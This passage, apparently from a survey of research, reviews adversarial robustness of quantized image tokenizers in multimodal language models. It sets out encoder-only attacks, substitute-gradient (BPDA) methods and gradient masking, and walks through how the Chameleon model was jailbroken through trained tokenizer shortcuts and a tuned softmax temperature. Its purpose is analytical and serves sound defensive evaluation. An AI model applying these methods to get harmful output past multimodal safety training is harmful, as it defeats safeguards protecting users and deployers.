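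These benchmarks also don't include an adversary, and a codebook that withstands random noise can still fail against a deliberate change of the same size. Suppose an encoder output is a sum of $n$ pixel values, each with weight $w$. If noise randomly raises or lowers each value by $\varepsilon$, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by about $w\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker can change every value in the same direction and move the output by $w\varepsilon n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, so the factor is about 28. If the output is just far enough from a codebook boundary to withstand typical random noise of 8/255, a deliberate change of about 0.3/255 to each value would push it across.

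Real encoders aren't linear, but they too are far more vulnerable to optimized perturbations than to random noise. In the MedITok experiment, 98% of answers were correct under random noise at 8/255, but only 1% were correct under an optimized perturbation within the same limit.

Mao and colleagues also converted the codes back into images to see what information was lost. Text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects came out badly. This gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why Q-MLLM resists FigStep, the attack that places the request in the image as text, although the two models use different encoders and codebooks.

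### Compressing an image and redrawing it

The most encouraging result under adaptive attack comes from image compression. The defence, a form of purification, compresses and reconstructs each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Compression discards fine detail, ideally including the attacker's perturbation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several compression methods on ImageNet against attackers who knew the defence.

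Most of the defences failed. Under a 400-step attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 71.0% to 0.3%. With a learned method called Hyperprior, it fell only from 79.2% to 78.9%. But replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers gave the attacker practically the same result, so the gradients had carried no useful information. When Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients, accuracy dropped to 1.0%. Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking, and the standard attack alone would have made it look like a near-perfect defence.

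A method called CRDR did better. It has a realism setting that controls how closely its reconstructions resemble natural photographs. At high realism, the decoder generates plausible texture to replace what compression removed. Under the same 400-step attack, accuracy was 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. Part of that difference existed before the attack, when accuracy was 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low realism. But high realism also kept a larger share of its starting accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

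Such figures depend heavily on the number of attack steps. After 10 steps the high-realism setting still scored 36.1%, nearly twice its final value. The score then fell more slowly, from 20.8% after 100 steps to 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400, so many more steps of the same attack would probably not bring it to zero. Räber and colleagues also tried substitute gradients and other adaptive attacks, in shorter runs of 10 steps, and at 4/255 none did much better than the true gradients. They conclude that the remaining resistance is genuine. A better attack could still overcome it, because they also found some masking at both settings, where the loss changed much more erratically than it did for the bare classifier.

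Even if the protection is real, it is limited. It nearly vanishes at 16/255, where accuracy at high realism was 1.3%, so it offers little against someone who can upload any image. When Räber and colleagues placed the high-realism method before 11 classifiers already trained to resist attacks, accuracy fell every time. They attribute the benefit to the redrawing and found compression alone insufficient. Q-MLLM has no redrawing step because its language model reads the codes directly.

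Loughzali and colleagues later applied the realism idea to image tokenizers. They retrained the decoders of four tokenizers to produce realistic pictures even from attacked codes, then gave those pictures to a classifier that diagnoses disease. They scored the classifier by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of sick and healthy patients and 0.5 for guessing. With MedITok, the new decoder raised the score under a fixed attack from 0.70 to 0.87. An adaptive attack with straight-through gradients lowered the score to about zero for MedITok and the other two tokenizers with learned codebooks.

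The exception was a tokenizer that uses finite scalar quantization, which rounds each coordinate to fixed levels and has no learned codebook. Its defended versions kept scores between 0.01 and 0.78 on two of the three sets of images. Loughzali and colleagues retrained each decoder on only 128 images, so a decoder trained on far more data could still partly hold up, as CRDR did.

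## Changing the codes by attacking the image encoder

An attacker can change an image's codes without differentiating the quantizer. The codes depend only on the encoder's output, so the attacker can push that output far from its original value and let the rounding step pick new codes. Two studies from 2026 test this attack, one on general-purpose image tokenizers and one on medical ones. Both find that the attack can make models badly misread images, but neither tests whether it can make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

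### Moving the vectors before quantization

For an image $v$ whose encoder outputs are $h_1(v), \dots, h_T(v)$, Bhagwatkar and colleagues look for a change $\delta$ within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(v+\delta) - h_i(v)\rVert^2 .$$

The formula contains no quantizer, codebook, language model or correct answer, so the attacker needs only the encoder's weights.

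Suppose a one-dimensional encoder has a slope of 100 and its codebook has a code at every whole number. An output of 0.3 becomes code 0. With a budget of 4/255, the attacker can move the output by about 1.57 in either direction, to 1.87 or −1.27, which the quantizer maps to code 2 or code −1. The attacker can therefore change the code without working out where the borders between codes are.

The search can't start from the unmodified image, because at $\delta = 0$ the squared distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses the same kind of objective against models that have no codebook, and starts from a copy of the image with a tiny amount of random noise added.

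The triangle inequality shows why the attacker can ignore the codebook. Let $\rho$ be the largest distance between any encoder output and its code, before or after the attack. If the attack moves an output by a distance $D$, the distance from its old code to its new one is at least $D - 2\rho$ and at most $D + 2\rho$. Rounding can therefore hide a movement that is small compared with $\rho$, but when $D$ is much larger than $\rho$, the code moves by almost the same distance as the output.

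### Results on general-purpose tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested three families of image tokenizers. TiTok turns an image into 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 codes each, and FlexTok produces a variable number of codes. They also tested larger models built on these tokenizers, including FuseLIP, which uses TiTok to match images with text, and UniTok-MLLM, which feeds UniTok's output to the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

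For comparison, they ran end-to-end attacks, which use gradients from the whole system. For classification, these attacks also use a straight-through estimator at the quantizer. The table gives the accuracy of the UniTok models at a budget of 2/255.

| Test | No attack | Encoder-only attack | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classification) | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 (classification) | 85.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
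| Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| VQAv2 (questions about images) | 73.2% | 43.9% | 14.4% |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 59.6% | 27.5% | 2.1% |
| GQA (questions about objects and relations) | 68.0% | 46.2% | 13.4% |

The end-to-end attack lowered average accuracy from 84.1% to 0.0% on classification and from 66.9% to 10.0% on question answering. The encoder-only attack lowered classification accuracy nearly as much, to 4.4%, but question-answering accuracy only to 39.2%. With its budget raised to 16/255, question-answering accuracy was still 29.8%.

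Part of the gap probably comes from yes-or-no questions and others that a language model can often answer without a usable picture, since it can still guess correctly when the image is destroyed. An end-to-end attack can instead push the model toward a particular wrong answer, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did in two runs, which targeted "maybe" and "word".

The encoder-only attack was also much weaker than the end-to-end attack against FuseLIP. The smaller version classified 86.0% of Imagenette pictures correctly with no attack and 70.7% under the encoder-only attack at 2/255, but only 2.6% under the end-to-end attack. So moving the vectors as far as possible takes little compute, but it is a crude substitute for an objective based on the model's actual output.

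The attack became weaker when Bhagwatkar and colleagues made it take the codes into account, by measuring the distance between quantized vectors instead. At 4/255, the smaller FuseLIP kept 50.2% accuracy under this version, compared with 37.8% under the original.

### Steering toward a chosen image

To make a model describe something specific, the attacker picks a target image $v^*$ and minimizes the distance to its features:

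$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(v+\delta) - h_i(v^*)\rVert^2 .$$

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used 2,000 steps and a budget of 4/255 to make UniTok-MLLM caption a photograph of a train as a panda in a zoo, and one of a motorcyclist as a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower. They selected these examples and report no success rate.

Zini and colleagues report success rates for four models with continuous image features. They paired 1,000 images at random with targets and used another language model to compare the resulting descriptions. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack that only pushed features away from their original values changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of cases for every model. The targeted attack succeeded in 41% of cases against Granite-Vision, 26% against FastVLM, 9% against Qwen2.5-VL and 2% against Phi-3.5-Vision.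 Larger budgets raised the highest targeted success rate only to 47%. They stopped after 50 steps, so a longer search might do better, but steering a description toward a target is clearly harder than disrupting it, even without a quantizer.

Image tokenizers also come with a decoder that can turn the codes back into a picture. After the targeted encoder attack, UniTok's decoded picture visibly resembled the target. After an end-to-end attack aimed at a particular class, the classifier gave that class, but the decoded picture still showed the original object. An attacker with gradients from the whole system can therefore change the answer without changing what the codes depict.

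### Why changing nearly every code can do nothing

Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted how many of TiTok's 128 codes changed during encoder-only attacks on FuseLIP. At 4/255, successful attacks changed about 127 codes, while attacks that failed to alter the classification changed 125 in the smaller model and 126 in the larger one. At 2/255, the failed attacks changed 77 and 118, respectively.

Every changed code counts equally in these figures, whether the new code is close to the old one or quite different. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction*, replaced the codes of an image with others from the same codebook and decoded the result. The picture looked almost the same as long as each replacement was among roughly the dozen codes nearest to the original.

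Large codebooks have more such neighbours. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) added noise to encoder outputs just before quantization and scored the decoded images by their statistical distance from real ones (lower is better). With LlamaGen's tokenizer, which has 16,384 codes, changing 42% of the codes raised the score only from 1.68 to 1.73. With MaskGIT's 1,024 codes, changing 40% raised it from 1.67 to 2.49.

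Loughzali and colleagues separated the two effects in a controlled experiment. Both versions of their attack push each encoder output toward the nearest border between codes. The "saturated" version gains nothing more from moving an output once its code has changed, while the "unbounded" version keeps pushing it. They ran both on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions, then trained a simple classifier to diagnose disease directly from the quantized features. The table gives the classifier's average AUC (area under the ROC curve) at 2/255 on their pixel scale, and how far the encoder outputs moved. Distances are comparable only within a row.

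| Tokenizer | AUC, no attack | AUC, stops when the code changes | AUC, keeps pushing | Distance moved, stopping → pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 21.6 → 50.2 |
| UniTok | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 11.3 → 22.8 |
| LlamaGen | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 35.9 → 75.3 |
| Finite scalar quantization | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.7 → 1.8 |

In MedITok, the stopping attack changed 99.3% of the codes and the pushing attack 98.6%, so the number of changed codes cannot explain the difference in harm. Loughzali and colleagues attribute the difference to displacement, or how far the vectors move. This fits the MedITok and UniTok results well, but displacement is not enough on its own, because LlamaGen's vectors also moved twice as far and diagnostic performance barely dropped. The direction of the movement must matter too, as must the information the classifier uses from the features.

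MedITok's score of 0.24 is well below 0.5, which is what guessing would give and about what we would expect if the attack had only erased information. The classifier tended to rank healthy patients as sicker than sick ones, even though the attack used no diagnoses. This may be because sick and healthy images occupy different regions of MedITok's feature space, so moving an image far from its starting point often puts it in the opposite region.

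The damage also depends on how a system uses the codes. When Loughzali and colleagues decoded the attacked codes into images and ran a separate classifier on them, MedITok still had an AUC of 0.92 under the pushing attack. An attack that used the diagnosis and gradients from that separate classifier drove the AUC on decoded images to 0.013 or less for all four tokenizers, while the classifier that reads features directly kept an AUC between 0.74 and 0.78. The direct classifier's results are the relevant ones for jailbreaks, because multimodal language models usually read the codes without first decoding them into images.

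### Questions to a medical language model

Loughzali and colleagues then attacked LLaVA-Med, the MedITok-based model that had withstood random noise. The attack used only MedITok's weights and did not depend on the question. They started with 99 image-question pairs. Without an attack, the model answered all of these questions correctly, such as which part of the body a scan shows.

| Budget | Codes changed, pushing | Distance | Still correct | Codes changed, stopping | Distance | Still correct |
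|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |

Almost every code had already changed at the smallest budget, so the fall from 59% to 1% must be due to which codes replaced the originals. Under the stopping attack, the model received a completely different sequence of codes and still answered nearly every question correctly.

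The results on the diagnostic questions are harder to interpret. At 8/255 the model reported disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had previously judged correctly, and called all six malignant skin lesions benign. But it missed disease in only three of ten diseased retinas and called only two of ten benign lesions malignant. In total, it reported disease in 14 of 17 retinas and called 14 of 16 lesions benign. This looks more like giving a default answer to an unreadable picture than reversing each diagnosis. At 4/255 the model reversed more of the retina diagnoses, missing disease in six of ten, but the counts are too small to show which explanation is right.

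The whole test used one model and 20 images from each of three datasets. The classifier results come from at most 256 images per condition and have no confidence intervals. The difference between 98% and 1% is too large to be sampling error, but small differences between tokenizers or defences may well be due to it.

### Retraining the encoder

Since the weakness lies in the encoder, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried to repair it there. Their method, adversarial fine-tuning, continues training the encoder on attacked images. Each step runs a short attack on the current encoder and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to undo the damage:

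$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal D}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i^{\theta}(v+\delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(v)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of training images and $h^{\text{orig}}$ is the encoder before retraining. The target is the original encoder's output for the clean image, so the new encoder should work in any system built around the old one. The codebook and language model do not change, and the training images need no labels. The idea comes from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to encoders with continuous outputs.

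The table shows average accuracy for the UniTok models, with the end-to-end attack in every attacked column.

| Budget in training | Classification, no attack | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Questions, no attack | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
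| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

One pass through ImageNet with a training budget of 4/255 gave considerably more protection, but lowered average classification accuracy by 1.7 points and question answering by 4.4 points. Larger training budgets lowered accuracy further and soon stopped adding protection. The drop was steeper than average on ImageNet, the hardest classification test, where accuracy without an attack fell from 67.3% to 58.3% with training at 8/255, and to 42.3% at 16/255.

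Retraining the whole system protected the training task better than retraining only the encoder, but it made the tokenizer worse for other uses. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained a TiTok classifier end to end on Imagenette, it scored 79.4% under attack at 2/255, against 64.4% for encoder-only retraining. When they put that tokenizer back into FuseLIP, accuracy on two image-retrieval tests with no attack fell to 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with 58.0% and 60.4% for encoder-only retraining.

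The retrained encoders look even better under the encoder-only attack, but those results are suspect. For TiTok encoders trained at 8/255 or more, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 changed an average of zero codes. Yet when the larger FuseLIP used one of these encoders, an end-to-end attack at 2/255 lowered its Imagenette accuracy from 89.6% to 69.0%. FuseLIP receives only the image's codes, so perturbations that change the codes must exist for about a fifth of those pictures. The encoder-only search most likely got stuck before finding them, so the end-to-end figures are more trustworthy.

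Keeping the new encoder close to the old one may also limit how robust it becomes. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped that requirement for models with continuous features. They took encoders already trained at large scale on attacked images and text, and trained the rest of the multimodal model around them. Under strong attacks, question-answering accuracy was 11.7% higher on average than with encoders held close to the original. This approach requires training the rest of the model instead of only replacing the encoder, and neither tokenizer study tried it with a codebook.

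### Six defences for medical tokenizers

Loughzali and colleagues compared six defences, including combinations. The table gives MedITok's average AUC under the pushing attack at 8/255. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Classifier reads the features | Classifier reads the decoded image |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| No defence | 0.10 | 0.70 |
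| Random noise on the pixels | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Stochastic quantization smoothing | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Retrained encoder | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Retrained decoder | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Retrained encoder and decoder | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The sixth defence combines the retrained encoder with stochastic quantization smoothing. It scored within 0.013 of the retrained encoder alone when the classifier read the features. Retraining the decoder cannot help that classifier, which reads the features before they reach the decoder.

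Adding noise to the pixels looks like the best defense here. It also worked for UniTok, but did almost nothing for LlamaGen or finite scalar quantization. Loughzali and colleagues don't report testing it against an attacker who expects the noise, who could average gradients over many random draws. Malik and colleagues also found that random changes to the image restored much of a model's accuracy, but their attacker had the model's weights and did not know about the random step.

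The retrained encoder did much worse than in the work of Bhagwatkar and colleagues. One likely reason is that Loughzali and colleagues used only 128 images per dataset, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used all of ImageNet, which has more than a million. Loughzali and colleagues also trained against a different objective, based on distance to the borders between codes. The resulting encoders resisted attacks that used this objective, with average AUCs between 0.80 and 0.92. But under an adaptive attack that used straight-through gradients and the diagnostic classifier's loss, the AUC fell to about zero for the three tokenizers with learned codebooks, as it had for the retrained decoders. A second attack, which limited the total size of the change instead of the largest change to a pixel, gave about the same result.

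### What the certified defence guarantees

Stochastic quantization smoothing is the only one of the six with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to the vectors at the quantization step, quantizes them several times and takes a majority vote. The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, a general method for turning a noisy vote into a provable bound. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability at least $p$ under that noise, no shift shorter than

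$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This bound covers shifts in the encoder's output, not changes to pixels, and the encoder can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large shift. Loughzali and colleagues estimated $p$ from 100 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100 agree, they can only conclude that $p \ge 0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.93$, which gives a radius of about $1.5\,\sigma$. The largest fixed noise level they tried was $\sigma = 0.1$, which gives a radius of about 0.15. The attacks in the earlier table moved MedITok's vectors by 22 to 50. Some of these quantizers normalize their vectors first, so the scales may differ, but the guarantee is unlikely to cover shifts that large. When tested, the defence preserved most of the AUC on decoded images under the two border attacks, but the AUC fell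 to zero on every tokenizer under the attack that used the diagnosis.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. With finite scalar quantization, Loughzali and colleagues certified at least 98% of answers on the chest X-rays and retinas, but accuracy was exactly 50%. A classifier that calls every patient healthy would get the same accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and all its answers could be certified.

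### From misread images to jailbreaks

A model that mistakes a train for a panda is describing misleading input normally, but a jailbreak has to overcome the training that makes the model refuse. The encoder-only objective includes neither the forbidden request nor the opening of a compliant answer, so the search does not favour images that make compliance more likely. Wrong answers about retinas and trains are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would produce a jailbreak.

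An attacker who already has a working jailbreak image could use the targeted version to give an innocent-looking photograph nearly the same features. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) used this approach on models with continuous features. It matched a harmless-looking picture to a malicious one in the encoder's output, paired it with a generic text prompt, and obtained harmful answers without access to the language model. For a quantized model, the few FigStep images that succeeded against Q-MLLM could serve as targets. But this would only disguise a known jailbreak, which helps attackers who plant images for someone else's chatbot to read but not users attacking their own chatbots.

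Q-MLLM's toxic-image detector is more vulnerable to encoder attacks than its patch codebook. Disrupting the encoder's output is enough to defeat the detector, and disruption is what these attacks do best. To get a jailbreak through the patch codebook, the attacker would need codes that make the language model comply.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues came closer to a jailbreak with their end-to-end attacks. They maximized the probability of a chosen caption, which is the jailbreak objective with different target words, and made UniTok-MLLM caption an ordinary tennis photograph with advice to sell one's stocks. So an attacker with the whole system's weights can make the model output chosen text even though a codebook discretizes the image. But the researchers did not ask the model for anything forbidden or measure how often it refuses harmful requests, with or without an attack.

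The evidence on whether retrained encoders would resist jailbreaks is better, but again it covers only continuous features. Malik and colleagues paired optimized images with harmful text prompts. Their robust models, which had not been trained on jailbreaks, produced substantially less toxic text at every attack strength they tried. *Robust CLIP* also reports resistance to jailbreak attacks. A retrained tokenizer might well resist jailbreaks that use small perturbations too. It is less likely to resist large ones. At 16/255, even the encoder-only attack cut UniTok's ImageNet accuracy to 3.8% after retraining at 8/255.

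## Substitute gradients through the quantizer

Encoder attacks change an image's codes without accounting for the effect on the language model's output. An attacker with all the weights would rather follow the gradient of the jailbreak objective $J$ from the model's answer back to the pixels. The quantizer's derivative is zero, so the attacker substitutes the derivative of a similar smooth function. This method predates jailbreaks, and in 2018 it broke a well-known defence that relied on discrete inputs.

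### Real codes forwards, a smooth function backwards

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $q$ be a layer with no useful derivative, and let $g$ be a differentiable function that behaves roughly like it. The forward pass runs $q$ as usual, so the rest of the model receives exactly what it would receive in normal use. Only the backward pass uses $g$:

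$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} \;\approx\; \left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial e}\right|_{e = q(h)} \cdot\; g'(h) \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial v}.$$

The straight-through estimator is the special case $g(h) = h$, whose derivative is 1. It suits any layer whose output stays close to its input.

The codebook again has codes at 0 and 1. The encoder is $h = 10v$ for a single pixel $v$ between 0 and 1, and $J(e) = -(e-1)^2$, so the model is most likely to comply when it receives code 1. The attacker starts at $v = 0.03$.

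1. In the forward pass, $h = 0.3$. The quantizer returns code 0, and $J = -1$.
2. In the backward pass, the derivative of $J$ at code 0 is 2, the stand-in contributes a factor of 1 and the encoder a factor of 10. The substitute gradient is 20, whereas the true one is $2 \times 0 \times 10 = 0$.
3. The attacker raises the pixel by 1/255, which takes $h$ to about 0.339.

The code is still 0 and $J$ hasn't improved, but the next substitute gradient is again 20. On the sixth step $h$ reaches 0.535, which changes the code to 1 and raises $J$ to 0. The true gradient would never have moved the pixel.

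The estimate can also point in the wrong direction. If $J(e) = 2e^2 - e$, code 1 is better for the attacker than code 0, but the slope at code 0 is $-1$, so each step pushes $h$ away from code 1. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is slightly wrong.

They also tried using the stand-in on both passes, which was useless against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another. Changing the example to $J(e) = -(e - 0.4)^2$ shows how this can go wrong. With the identity function on both passes, the search settles at $h = 0.4$, where $J$ is 0 and the attack looks perfect. But the real quantizer rounds 0.4 to code 0, where $J$ is $-0.16$, so the attack does worse on the real system than the search indicated.

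Since developers usually train the quantizer with a straight-through estimate, a quantized model practically comes with a usable substitute gradient. Zhao and colleagues mention a "gradient approximation technique" for training Q-MLLM's codebooks, in the same paper that argues that the codebooks block an attacker's gradient. If the approximation carried no information about the pixels' effect on the output, the layers before the quantizer could not have learned from the language model's errors. (Training averages the estimate over hundreds of thousands of images, though, while an attacker needs it to work on one.)

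The commitment loss also helps the attacker, because the identity function approximates the quantizer better when encoder outputs lie close to their codes. A developer could make the straight-through estimate less accurate by using a coarser codebook, which increases rounding errors, but this would also lose image detail.

### Thermometer encoding

The precedent comes from image classifiers, where *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced every pixel value with a row of bits. With $l$ levels, bit $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$, so ten levels turn 0.66 into 1111110000. The aim was to stop the classifier from responding almost linearly to its input, a behavior many researchers blamed for its vulnerability.

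Ordinary gradient descent does not work on bits, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for discrete inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). They used it both to test the defence and for adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, rose from 50.00% to 79.16% under the strongest known white-box attack.

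Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit, on the backward pass only, with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\bigl(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\bigr).$$

For $x = 0.66$, the first ramp has the value 0.56 and the sixth 0.06, while the real bits are both 1. The ramps approximate the bits poorly, but the attack uses only their slopes, and every ramp that starts below the pixel's value has a slope of 1. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

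| Classifier | Under LS-PGA | Under a better gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Ordinary pixels with adversarial training | not applicable | 47% |

On its own, the encoding gave no measurable protection. Even at half the budget, BPDA left the classifier with 1% accuracy.

Combining the encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA, the attack used in training, which left the classifier unprepared for stronger attacks. So a discrete input step can make a model less safe if it keeps developers from finding the attacks they should train against.

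The original results already gave reason to doubt LS-PGA's gradient. Images made to fool a different classifier, with no gradient from the thermometer model, cut its accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, with full access to the weights, cut it only to 80%. An attacker with less access should not do better, and when one does, the cause is usually a bad gradient in the attack with more access.

Athalye and colleagues also count it as a sign of trouble when an attack with no limit on pixel changes still fails. Zhao and colleagues ran the pixel attack ImgJP on Q-MLLM without such a limit, and it failed on all 520 requests. This sign is less conclusive for jailbreaks than for classifiers, because unlimited changes can always turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but a picture that makes a given model comply may not exist.

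Besides thermometer encoding, the same team used the identity function to get gradients through two other defences, JPEG compression and rounding pixels to fewer bits. Seven of nine defences at a leading machine learning conference that year depended on useless gradients, and the team's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

### Two stand-ins for Chameleon's tokenizer

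Rando and colleagues brought the idea to jailbreaks in October 2024 with their attack on Chameleon, Meta's open model that reads images as codes. The plain identity function does not fit this model because the step it would replace has inputs and outputs of different lengths. Chameleon's encoder produces 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, the quantizer turns each vector into a code, and the language model looks that code up in its own table to get a vector of 4,096 numbers.

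So the team trained small two-layer networks to bridge the gap, which they call tokenizer shortcuts:

- The embedding shortcut maps the 256 numbers directly to 4,096. In training, its output had to point in the same direction as the vector that the real tokenizer and lookup would have delivered.
- The one-hot shortcut predicts which code the quantizer would choose. It gives a probability to each of 16,384 vocabulary entries, and the language model receives the average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

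Both networks process each of the 1,024 positions separately. The team trained them on a public image collection because Chameleon's training data is private.

The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon and 80 forbidden requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each request, the attack started from an ordinary picture, took 500 gradient steps with no limit on how much the picture could change, and kept the image with the lowest loss. Two other language models judged whether the answer was unsafe and whether it was a refusal.

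### What survives when the real quantizer returns

Rando and colleagues tested the finished images in two ways. They left the shortcut in the forward pass, where it replaces Chameleon's quantizer, and they also removed it and fed the images to Chameleon as Meta released it. These are attack success rates:

| Stand-in used to find the image | Shortcut still in place | Real quantizer restored |
|---|---|---|
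| Embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Only the right-hand column tests discretization, because it shows the result of sending an image to an unmodified copy of Chameleon, while the middle column is for a modified model.

The embedding shortcut's images are useless there, probably for the same reason as in the toy example with the optimum at 0.4. The shortcut can output any vector, including vectors far from every entry in the language model's table, and the search probably exploited those. The one-hot shortcut can only blend existing entries, so its images are more likely to end up near codes that have the intended effect.

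The 47.5% success rate is still a serious problem for the defence. The attack worked on 38 of 80 requests, compared with two when the requests were sent without an image. An attacker with the weights can use a gradient to find images that jailbreak a fully quantized model.

The paper's result probably understates what such an attacker can do. As the paper describes it, the search used the one-hot shortcut on both the forward and backward passes, an arrangement that worked much less well against thermometer encoding. Standard BPDA would run the real quantizer on the forward pass and use the shortcut only to compute the gradient. Even without that change, an attacker could check candidate images against the real quantizer during the search and keep the one that does best there, rather than the one with the lowest loss through the shortcut. The paper reports neither variant.

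The abstract reports jailbreak images for 72.5% of requests, but that figure does not estimate the risk to an unmodified Chameleon. It comes from a different experiment, in which the team used the embedding shortcut to optimize a single image on ten or twenty training requests, then tried it on the 80 test requests. The paper does not state whether the shortcut stayed in the forward pass for this test, but it almost certainly did, since images from that shortcut scored 0.0% without it. The best single image from the one-hot shortcut reached 53.8%, and the paper gives no figure for it with the real quantizer explicitly restored.

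### Why the softmax temperature matters

The one-hot shortcut worked only after the team tuned one setting. The network gives each vocabulary entry a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharp the result is. With two entries that score 10 and 0, the leading entry gets probability 0.99995 at $T = 1$ and 0.84 at $T = 6$. The derivative of that probability with respect to its score is $p(1-p)/T$, which is about 0.000045 at $T = 1$ and 0.022 at $T = 6$, roughly 490 times as large.

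The shortcut had learned its task so well that it was nearly always certain of the right code. At $T = 1$ it therefore behaved almost like the quantizer itself, flat nearly everywhere with sudden jumps, and brought back the problem it was meant to solve. A high temperature causes the opposite problem. The language model then receives a blend of many embeddings, which no real image can produce, and an image that works through the blend may not work through the quantizer. The results follow this pattern:

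| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut still in place | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Real quantizer restored | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

At temperatures of 2 and 4, restoring the quantizer made almost no difference, but at 8 it removed most of the successes. The peak at 6 is so narrow that it may be partly luck. Rando and colleagues warn that success varies drastically with choices like the temperature.

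This table is the best reason to be sceptical of Q-MLLM's perfect score against ImgJP. If the team had tried only a temperature of 1, they would have measured 0.0% against the real quantizer and could have reported that the quantizer stops every optimized image, even though the model would have been just as vulnerable.

### Compared with text search

The team's text attack with greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 63.8% of the same requests. The paper concludes that images outperform text, but that holds only with the shortcut in place, and even there the gap between 71.3% and 63.8% is six requests out of 80, which could be chance. Against the real quantizer the order reverses, with 47.5% for images and 63.8% for text. (The text attack never involves the image tokenizer, so its figure needs no correction.)

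Image attacks still took less compute than text attacks. Both needed about 100 steps to succeed. An image step takes one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens. A text step takes one backward pass over 20 tokens and 512 forward passes to test candidate strings. Rando and colleagues count a backward pass as three forward passes, which gives 400,000 units of work for the image attack and 1,060,000 for the text attack. The ratio is 2.65, which the abstract rounds to three.

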